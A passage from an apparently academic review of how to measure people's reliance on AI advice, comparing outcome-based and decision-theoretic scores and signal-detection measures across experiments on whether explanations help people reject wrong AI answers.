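If explanations make people accept too many wrong answers, one remedy is to change how the AI presents the explanations. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways to do this with 400 crowd workers. Each participant answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice generated by GPT-4o and answered again. For each question, the advice was randomly chosen to be good or bad.

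The control group saw a recommended answer and an explanation supporting it. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. For a third group, Bo and colleagues highlighted the words that the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth group saw an argument for the answer but not the answer itself, so participants had to work it out.

Bo and colleagues adapted Schemmer's two scores and combined them into a ratio:

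appropriate reliance ratio = relative AI reliance / (1 − relative self-reliance)

The judge with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 has a ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean she follows good and bad advice equally often.

On the LSAT questions, highlighting and unstated answers both made participants significantly better at resisting wrong advice. They also seemed to make participants less willing to follow right advice, though not significantly. Neither significantly improved the ratio. Only the disclaimer did, and participants followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. On the jars, nothing improved the ratio. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes the same trade-off in earlier research, where measures that force people to think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

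The disclaimer's success is weak evidence because it was the only significant improvement in the ratio among twelve comparisons. Three of these tested the three interventions on the LSAT, and the other nine tested the same interventions on the jars under three definitions of reliance. The disclaimer also made no significant difference to accuracy. Across all groups, LSAT accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if participants had ended up with the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

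The ratio can also rise simply because people become more cautious. The two participants in Wixted's memory test discriminate about equally well, but the ratio would be 5.25 for the more cautious one and 1.96 for the other. Caution can't entirely explain the disclaimer result, because participants who saw the disclaimer also followed right advice more often.

In the jar task, the measured rate of reliance on the AI depended on how Bo and colleagues defined reliance. The rate was 79.7% of trials if any movement towards the advice counted, 60.7% if participants had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost completely.

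### One judge, several over-reliance rates

Researchers don't agree on what counts as appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis found three main approaches in their 22 experiments. Ten used what they call the *traditional* view, which is based on counts of the final answers people give when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Ten used Schemmer's pair, the *appropriateness* view. Two used the *dominance* view, which is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. The table shows how four sequences of events are classified under each view.

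| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |

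Someone who switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one relies on the AI appropriately under one definition and over-relies on it under another, though the result counts as good under both.

The disagreement over terms also changes the measured rate of over-reliance, even when the decisions are the same. In the example of 100 yes/no questions, the judge switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 9 cases. Raees and Papangelis give a formula for over-reliance that divides this by all 40 initial disagreements, for a rate of 22.5%. If the denominator is only the 15 disagreements in which the judge is initially right, the rate is 60%. Under the traditional view, the 10 errors she shares with the AI also count, so she accepts 19 of its 25 wrong answers, or 76%.

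Bo and colleagues also differ from Schemmer in counting a switch from one wrong LSAT answer to another as over-reliance, because they think the person would have done better to keep thinking and learn something. Their participants started with the right answer only 36% of the time, so much of the over-reliance they measured probably comes from switches that didn't affect accuracy. Their measure of relative self-reliance covers more cases than Schemmer's measure of the same name.

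A score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

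All of these definitions are hard to apply to answers from language models, which can be partly correct. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of a programmer who accepts code with a security vulnerability. The code may otherwise do exactly what she asked for, so calling the whole answer right ignores the vulnerability, and calling it wrong ignores the parts that work. They also note that people now ask for advice about relationships and careers, where there may be no clear standard of correctness.

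### A sensible choice that turns out badly

Researchers disagree most deeply about whether to judge reliance by how a decision turned out or by whether it was reasonable at the time. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, include both ideas in one definition. They first describe appropriate reliance as relying on an AI system when it is accurate, then add that "when it is more accurate than people" might be more precise.

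*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that scoring by outcome is a mistake. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of questions of a certain kind, the judge is right on 60%, and she can't tell which ones the AI will get wrong. Her best policy is to follow the AI every time, but her relative self-reliance would then be 0, the worst possible score. If she overruled the AI at random on half the questions, her relative self-reliance would rise to about 0.5, but her accuracy would fall from 90% to about 75%.

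Scoring by outcome can also lead to contradictory advice. When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, this suggests that they should follow it more. But when researchers sort the errors by outcome, they often find that most came from accepting the AI's wrong answers, which looks like over-reliance and suggests that people should follow it less.

Another problem is that outcome scores treat all mistakes alike. They count one case of over-reliance whenever a judge follows the AI and it turns out to be wrong. But if she and the AI were almost equally likely to be right, she lost very little by following it. If she was far more likely to be right, she made a serious error of judgment.

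Fok and Weld distinguished *outcome-graded* reliance from *strategy-graded* reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI was expected to do better. Guo and colleagues then developed a way to measure strategy-graded reliance.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

In this framework, the decision-maker has an answer of her own and one from the AI, and she chooses between them. Her *reliance level* is the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when the two differ:

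γ = Pr(a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H)

Here a is the judge's final answer, y^AI is the AI's answer and y^H is the judge's own answer. The *appropriate reliance level* is the level that an ideal agent would have. The judge over-relies on the AI if her level is higher than this and under-relies if it is lower. Because the definition compares levels, a single decision can't count as over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues then compare four expected payoffs:

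- R∅, the *rational baseline*, is the payoff from always using the AI's answer or always using the person's, whichever is better.
- R, the rational benchmark, is what an ideal agent could earn by choosing between the two answers case by case.
- R^m(γ) is the most an ideal agent could earn if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real judge does.
- B is what the real judge earns.

The difference Δ = R − R∅ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing well between the two answers. Subtracting the judge's payoff from the benchmark gives her total loss, R − B. Adding and subtracting R^m(γ) divides this into two parts:

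R − B = (R − R^m(γ)) + (R^m(γ) − B)

The first part arises because she follows the AI too often or too rarely. An ideal agent with her reliance level would lose the same amount. The second part arises because she follows it in the wrong cases, since the ideal agent follows it equally often and still does better. Dividing each part by Δ gives

reliance loss = (R − R^m(γ)) / Δ

discrimination loss = (R^m(γ) − B) / Δ

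The example of 100 yes/no questions shows how the calculation works. Suppose an ideal agent can recognise three kinds of question among the 40 disagreements:

| Kind of question | Disagreements | AI right | Judge right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Unusual | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Trick | 11 | 3 | 8 |

The judge and the AI both start with the right answer on 50 other questions, which adds 50 to every total. The judge would get 75 right answers by always following the AI and 65 by always keeping her own, so the baseline R∅ is 75. The ideal agent follows the AI on routine questions and keeps the judge's answer on the rest. Its total, R, is 50 + 18 + 5 + 8 = 81, so Δ is 81 − 75 = 6. Its reliance level is 20/40, or 50%.

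The judge followed the AI in 29 of the 40 disagreements (72.5%). An ideal agent that had to follow it equally often would do so on the 20 routine questions and 9 unusual ones, and get 50 + 18 + 4 + 8 = 80. She got 76. Her reliance loss is therefore 1/6 (17%), and her discrimination loss is 4/6 (67%).

By the definition above, she over-relies on the AI by a wide margin, but this accounts for only one lost answer. She and the AI are almost equally good at unusual questions, so following it on all nine barely lowers her score. The other four lost answers come from following it on the wrong questions. Persuading her to follow it less would hardly help unless she also learned which questions to follow it on.

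Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the LSAT data from Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations failed to improve accuracy because they made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal agent would have, but the reliance loss was very small. Most of the gap between their payoffs and the benchmark was discrimination loss. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. These results cast doubt on the idea that over-reliance was what held participants back.

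Telling people how accurate they and the AI are may be enough to reduce reliance loss, but reducing discrimination loss requires something that distinguishes the cases in which the AI is likely to fail. In an experiment with 249 people on logical reasoning, He and colleagues used a tutorial to correct participants' estimates of their own ability. People who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately, though not significantly so, while those who had underestimated themselves did significantly worse. Learning about their general ability apparently did not help people recognize when to rely on their own judgment.

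The LSAT result depends on how Guo and colleagues modelled the ideal agent. Participants who saw the AI's answer had not first answered on their own, so the framework takes its "human" answer from the distribution of people's answers to each question rather than from the same person. The main analysis also treats the experiment's data as the true distribution, which overstates what an ideal agent could achieve. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with coarser signals and reached the same conclusion.

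Careful people can still have a large discrimination loss. An exam candidate who can't do integrals could have a loss close to the maximum, because an ideal agent might distinguish kinds of problem that look identical to her.

### The case for the simpler scores

Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and the two acceptance rates are much easier to calculate than the losses. A researcher needs only the correct answers and a record of what people did, and doesn't have to decide what an ideal agent would know, estimate probabilities from texts that appear only once, or choose payoffs. Two researchers with the same data and the same definition will get the same scores.

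The pair also shows both kinds of error. If relative self-reliance falls while relative AI reliance rises, people are giving up more of their own right answers but also accepting more good corrections. Reliance loss alone doesn't show whether people follow the AI too often or too rarely, so a reader also needs the two reliance levels.

A judge who accepts a wrong answer may have made a reasonable choice and been unlucky, but this objection is weaker when researchers compare groups. If they randomly assign people to see the same answers with or without an explanation, both groups face the same unlucky cases. If one group then accepts fewer of the wrong answers and just as many of the right ones, luck with the questions can't explain the difference. The objection still applies if researchers call either group's behaviour inappropriate.

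In some settings, the outcome matters more than whether the decision was reasonable. A hospital that relies on a doctor to catch an AI system's errors needs to know how often she misses them, even if accepting each answer was reasonable. Her wrong-acceptance rate measures this, while a low discrimination loss might mean only that nobody could have done better with the information she had.

The simpler scores are less useful when one improves and the other gets worse. Suppose a new explanation raises the judge's relative AI reliance from 0.8 to 0.96 and lowers her relative self-reliance from 0.4 to 0.2. In the example, the AI could correct her in 25 cases and mislead her in 15, so she gains four right answers and loses three. With 15 cases of the first kind and 25 of the second, the same change in scores would make her gain 2.4 right answers on average and lose 5. The scores alone don't show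 whether the explanation helped, because that also depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs and, if some errors are worse than others, on how much worse they are.

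## Why do the measures disagree about the same explanation?

The table applies several measures to the invented example of 100 AI answers, 80 of them right. Only the scoring changes from row to row, and bold marks the highest score.

| Measure | AI answer alone | Explanation A | Explanation B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 56 | **68** | 66 |
| Answers accepted | 60 | **80** | 58 |
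| Right-acceptance rate minus wrong-acceptance rate | 0 points | 0 points | **35 points** |
| Judge's payoff if accepting a wrong answer costs 4 | 0 | 0 | **28** |
| Value of her verdicts to an ideal agent if each correct judgement scores 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Explanation A ranks higher than B on accuracy and agreement, but lower on discrimination, and on payoff when wrong acceptances carry a large penalty. Accepting every answer would give 80 correct decisions, more than the judge makes with either explanation.

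We can't calculate simulatability from these counts. They record whether each answer was right and whether the judge accepted it, but a simulatability test compares her predictions of the model's output with the actual output. The counts would be the same whether she became excellent at predicting the model with explanation A or learned nothing about it.

### Predicting a model and correcting it

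Unlike the other measures, simulatability therefore tests whether people can predict the model's output rather than the truth. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model also make better use of it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, and most of them had help from a model.

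Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. One version of the model used all eight, and the other used only size and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw a transparent model, with its formula on display, and others saw only its prices. The formula for the two-feature version was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

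Both versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. A control group worked without a model.

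People who saw the transparent two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. The transparent eight-feature model was the hardest to predict, so transparency alone wasn't enough. For the ten ordinary apartments out of twelve, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by staying closer to its prices. But people with the transparent two-feature model stayed no closer than people with the opaque eight-feature one.

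To test whether people would correct a large error, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it predicted a price of about $1.5 million. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this prediction than people who couldn't. The apartment has no true price, but the control group gave lower estimates. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's.

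Participants' guesses about the model's price suggest one reason for the result. People who couldn't see the formula apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they predicted a lower price than it gave. They failed to simulate the model, but their low guess was still on the screen when they made their own estimate, and it may have pulled that estimate down to a more sensible level. People who could see the formula predicted the model's high price more accurately, and that price may have pulled their own estimates up.

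The other three experiments varied the procedure:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did seeing the formula make people correct the large error less? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw any model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing what the model would predict, and half saw a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

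In the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also measured the weight of advice, and again found no significant difference between the transparent two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one. In a pilot version, people estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's price for it. Those with the transparent two-feature model gave first estimates closer to the model's price, probably because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments. An explanation that makes a model easy to simulate can therefore change the first estimates that researchers use to measure reliance. The final version avoided this by collecting all the first estimates before introducing the model.

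The fourth experiment tested whether the formula distracts people from the apartment itself. Participants weren't asked to guess the model's price this time, so that guess couldn't influence their final estimates. Without a warning, people who saw the formula still stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than people who did not, both for the original odd apartment and for one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people's estimates moved further from the model's, and the difference between those who saw the formula and those who did not was no longer significant.

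Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take this as support for information overload. The two-feature formula contains only three numbers, so "distraction" may be a better word. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the warning removed the problem entirely. Still, the first, second and fourth experiments show that making a model easier to predict can make its errors harder to correct.

### Tasks that force people to use the explanation

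A prediction test also changes how people treat an explanation, because they often can't do the test without it, whereas they can ignore it when making their own decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared the two situations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), using photographs of 24 plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients.

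A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and gave one of two kinds of explanation. One kind showed four plates that the AI treated as similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had identified, sometimes wrongly. For example, the AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the explanation and the plate's true fat content, and predicted the AI's decision. In the decision experiment, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and decided for themselves. Everyone saw explanations that showed similar plates for half the questions and ingredient lists for the other half.

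| Measure | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Similar plates 3.55, ingredients 3.40 | Similar plates 3.44, ingredients 3.68 |
| Explanation that more people trusted | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that more people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with each | No significant difference |
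| Accuracy when the AI went wrong | Similar plates 40%, ingredients 41% | Similar plates 63%, ingredients 48% |

People trusted and preferred a different explanation in each task, but their accuracy didn't show the same reversal. They predicted the AI equally well with either explanation, and were 15 points better at correcting its mistakes with similar plates. When the AI was right, people making their own decisions were correct 78% of the time with similar plates and 81% with ingredient lists, not a significant difference.

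Buçinca and colleagues suggest that mental effort explains the reversal. People in the prediction experiment had to work through the explanations. They found ingredient lists more demanding, so they preferred the easier kind. People making their own decisions could avoid the work by accepting the AI's answer. They may also have thought an AI with a more demanding explanation was more competent.

A small follow-up gives this account some support. Eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had. But they also accepted the AI's wrong answers more often with similar plates, the opposite of what happened in the decision experiment.

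The two main experiments differed in more than attention. People predicting the AI's answer knew the true fat content and did not see that answer, while people making decisions saw the answer and had to judge the fat content themselves. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with the same main results, so the reversal is probably not due to chance, but the design can't show that attention caused it.

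### The choice of comparison group

The nutrition figures quoted earlier, 46% for people alone and 74% for people with the AI and its explanations, come from this decision experiment. Another group saw only the AI's answer and was right 68% of the time. The gain with explanations is 28 points over people alone but 6 points over this group.

The 6-point gain is significant by the test that Buçinca and colleagues used, but only 19 people saw the AI's answer alone. The test also treats the 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, so the result is less certain than the test makes it appear.

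### Base rates and payoffs

Accuracy also depends on the base rate, b. In the 100-answer example, the earlier formula gives an accuracy of 0.2 + 0.6b for explanation A and 0.7 − 0.05b for B. These are equal when b is about 77%, so A is slightly ahead at the original base rate of 80%. If only half the AI's answers were right, accuracy would be 50% with A and 67.5% with B. The judge's discrimination would not change, provided she accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

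*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar pattern among 240 real participants, who judged whether used cars were overpriced. The AI judged 75% of the cars correctly. Some participants saw only its overall answer, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with rationales written by GPT-5.1.

| | Overall answer only | With assessments and rationales |
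| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Difference between the two rates | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by 5 points because people followed a mostly correct AI more often. The gap between how often they accepted correct advice and how often they accepted incorrect advice hardly changed. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, accuracy would have risen by only 0.6 points, and with one that was right a quarter of the time, it would have fallen by about 4 points. The paper calls these accuracy figures appropriate reliance.

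Changing the payoffs can reverse a ranking in the same way. With the earlier payoffs and a penalty of c for accepting a wrong answer, the judge earns 64 − 16c with explanation A and 52 − 6c with B, so B is better once c exceeds 1.2. Counting correct decisions is equivalent to setting c to 1, slightly below that threshold, so it ranks A higher.

An explanation that raises the right-acceptance rate and lowers the wrong-acceptance rate, as B does, improves on the AI's answer alone whatever the base rate and payoffs. If both rates rise, as they do with A and in the car experiment, whether the explanation helps depends on how often the AI is right and how serious its errors are.

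### Ideal use and actual use

Some measures describe what people did with an explanation, and others describe what an ideal agent could have done with it, so they can disagree. For example, the random highlighting that Guo and colleagues analysed raised people's accuracy, but it would not help an ideal agent who had the hotel review and the classifier's answer.

People can also make worse decisions than their information allows. In their visual-puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the responses of students who had seen the AI's probability for each option. The rule accepted the AI's answer if the two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer.

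| Who decides | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Found the correct answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Rule | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |

The students corrected slightly more of the AI's errors than the rule did, but they also rejected far more of its right answers. They therefore rank above the rule on error correction but below it on accuracy. Cohen and colleagues devised the rule after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles. Even so, the probabilities seem to have contained useful information that the students missed.

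### Several measures on the same written explanations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested formulas as explanations, and Buçinca and colleagues tested photographs and ingredient lists. Neither group tested the fluent explanations that language models now write, which could affect people differently.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy, reliance and confidence in the same experiment. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o's answers were right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

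People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only an answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and there was no evidence that explanations changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, but they made people slower to decide.

Relying more on an AI that is right 70% of the time would normally raise accuracy. For accuracy to stay the same, the share of wrong answers people accept has to rise more than twice as much as the share of right answers they accept, because there are fewer wrong answers. An exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues points in this direction. With explanations, acceptance of wrong answers rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones, and sometimes more. About 30% of participants were more accurate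 than the AI when they saw its answer alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with 23% in the two conditions with persuasive explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant.

In both the car experiment and this one, explanations made people follow the AI more, and neither experiment showed that they improved discrimination. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have called the explanations a success in the car experiment and a failure in this one.

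Marusich and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Martens and colleagues had a language model turn SHAP values into short stories. People who read the stories understood the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw values, but agreed with its decisions no more often. Similarly, in the apartment experiment, people who could predict the two-feature model's price estimates didn't follow them more closely.

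The measures sometimes agree about written explanations. On the LSAT questions used by Cohen and colleagues, the AI-written rationales that led to the best decisions also received the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. The measures agreed less on the visual puzzles, where students with rationales accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected few of its errors. Students gave the probabilities the highest average ratings on these puzzles, including 4.42 out of 5 for clarity, compared with 3.50 for the rationales.

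### Real conflicts and different questions

Most of these disagreements arise because the measures capture different things. People found the transparent apartment model easier to predict but its large errors harder to correct, and these findings are compatible. Being able to predict a model is also useful beyond the judge's decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues relied on this ability when they saw from the formula how much the model added for each bathroom and designed apartments that would make it fail.

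Problems arise when a researcher treats one measure as a substitute for another. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses forward simulation as its main measure and acknowledges that the results may not carry over to people and AI working together, yet it calls the ability to predict the AI's decisions a minimal requirement. That is reasonable for an explanation meant to describe a model, but too strict for one meant to help a judge. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, highlighted punctuation marks help the user reject wrong answers without helping her predict what the model will do.

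Other disagreements are real conflicts. In the food experiment, 68% of people said the AI with ingredient lists was more helpful, yet they were no more accurate overall with the lists and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes. Their opinion is good evidence that they liked the lists, but it conflicts with the evidence on whether the lists helped them. Studies can also conflict when they use the same measure and comparison. Buçinca and colleagues found that explanations improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone, while Marusich and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues found no significant improvement. The tasks and explanations differed, and no experiment has shown which difference caused the conflict.

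Every score in the first table is correct, but the scores still conflict for a designer who has to choose between explanations A and B. A is better when the AI is right often enough and its errors do little enough harm. But whenever the base rate and the harm from errors make A better than B, accepting every AI answer would be better still, so any reason to choose A over B is also a reason not to ask the judge to decide.

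## Which measures can detect an explanation that persuades without informing?

In the 100-answer example, explanation A made the judge accept more answers without helping her tell right ones from wrong ones. Her accuracy still rose by 12 points, but only because most of the AI's answers were right.

### How the base rate turns persuasion into accuracy

For a judge who can only accept or reject, the earlier formula for accuracy depends on the base rate b and the two acceptance rates, r and w:

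accuracy = br + (1 − b)(1 − w)

If an explanation changes the acceptance rates by Δr and Δw, accuracy changes by bΔr − (1 − b)Δw. When both rates rise by the same amount δ, the change is δ(2b − 1), so accuracy rises if the AI is right more than half the time and falls if it is right less often than that. The table shows what happens when both rates rise from 60% to 80%.

| Base rate | Accuracy at 60% and 60% | Accuracy at 80% and 80% | Change |
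| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 58% | 74% | +16 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 46% | 38% | −8 points |

The judge behaves the same way in all three rows. At a base rate of 50%, the formula reduces to ½ + ½(r − w), so accuracy depends only on the gap between the two acceptance rates.

An experiment with an early version of ChatGPT shows how much the base rate can hide. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, aiming to fool readers. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and some saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation. Each group had 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

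| What participants saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Claim, ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Overall, people were as accurate with the explanations as with the paragraphs, and read them in less than half the time. But where ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance. If they had behaved the same way with a system that was right half the time, their accuracy would have been 61%, against 66.5% with the paragraphs. By the same arithmetic, the explanations lead to higher accuracy than the paragraphs only when the system is right more than about 70% of the time.

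Participants commonly told Si and colleagues that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. No group saw the verdict without the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the verdict or the explanation misled them.

### Discrimination and the criterion

When half the answers in a set are wrong, equal rises in r and w don't look like a benefit, but this doesn't solve the whole problem, as signal detection theory shows. In its standard model, each answer gives the judge some impression of being right, and she accepts it if the impression is stronger than a threshold. The impressions from right answers and from wrong answers form two bell curves with the same spread, and the curve for right answers has a higher mean if she can tell them apart at all.

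*Sensitivity*, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use these formulas to study when language models choose to act, and they apply equally to a judge:

d′ = z(r) − z(w)

criterion = −½ [z(r) + z(w)]

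Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive criterion means the judge is reluctant to accept, and a negative one means she is inclined to accept.

In the 100-answer example, the judge has a d′ of 0 and a criterion of −0.25 when she sees the answers alone. Explanation A leaves d′ at 0 and moves the criterion to −0.84. Explanation B raises d′ to 0.91 and moves the criterion to 0.07. The two participants in Wixted's memory test have d′ values of 1.99 and 2.05, although the gaps between their hit and false alarm rates were 68 and 48 points.

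The gap r − w can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a judge has a d′ of 1 but is so cautious that she accepts only 16% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. An explanation that only lowered her threshold could raise these rates to 69% and 31%. The gap would grow from 14 points to 38, and her accuracy on a balanced set would rise from 57% to 69%, although d′ would still be 1. So a purely persuasive explanation can improve even balanced accuracy if judges start out too cautious.

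The price of using d′ is that it assumes the two bell curves. Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, score the content of film recommendations with an alternative that makes no such assumption. For a judge with r at least as high as w, it is

A′ = 0.5 + (r − w)(1 + r − w) / [4r(1 − w)]

A′ is 0.5 for no discrimination and 1 for perfect discrimination. A conclusion that holds for both scores doesn't depend on the shape of the curves.

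Criteria are harder to compare across experiments because, as Dong and colleagues point out, a criterion estimated from right-or-wrong labels depends on the mix of cases in the test. The criteria of two groups who judged the same answers can be compared, but a criterion from a study of exam problems is a poor guide to one from a study of hotel reviews.

### Exam problems the judges could not solve

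The experiment by Palod and colleagues comes closest to testing for pure persuasion, because its participants judged answers to exam problems that most of them couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had about 25 participants.

All the answers came from the language model DeepSeek R1. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by another model. The fourth read a rationale by DeepSeek V3, which was told to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth read V3's reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might not be. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the two acceptance rates and don't appear in the paper.

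| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Supporting rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 0.57 | −0.39 |
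| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and supporting rationales are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. People who read the trace told them apart about as well as people who read both sides, whether measured by the gap, d′ or A′ (0.68 for the trace and 0.67 for both sides). Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points but didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, whereas a purely persuasive explanation would have raised both.

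The two groups were equally accurate, at 60.4% each. On a balanced set, this means the gap between r and w was also equal. The groups differed in their criterion, since people who read the trace were readier to accept. Palod and colleagues noticed the tie but attributed it to different causes, with the trace making people say "correct" more often and the two-sided explanation making them more discerning.

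That difference matters if accepting a wrong answer carries a high penalty. Suppose a judge gains 1 point for accepting a right answer, loses points for accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 for rejecting. The judge scores higher with the two-sided explanation than with the trace if the penalty is above about 1.03 points. Above about 1.44, the judge would do better to reject every answer than to use either explanation, so the two-sided explanation is the best choice only in the narrow range between those two values.

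Palod and colleagues also say that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. By the rates above, the summary group did too. The supporting rationale fits their description best, because acceptance of both right and wrong answers rose, though it rose more for right answers. A second set of figures in the paper implies slightly different rates, including a wrong-acceptance rate for the trace about two points above the baseline, but the ranking by d′ stays the same.

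Their main score is *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = (1 − b)w / [br + (1 − b)w]

False trust was 47.3% for the answer alone, 43.9% for the supporting rationale, 43.6% for the summary, 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for the two-sided explanation. It was lower with every kind of explanation than with none, although the paper's introduction reports a significant increase for traces and supporting rationales. Palod and colleagues attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned people to conditions at random, so limited knowledge should have affected every group.

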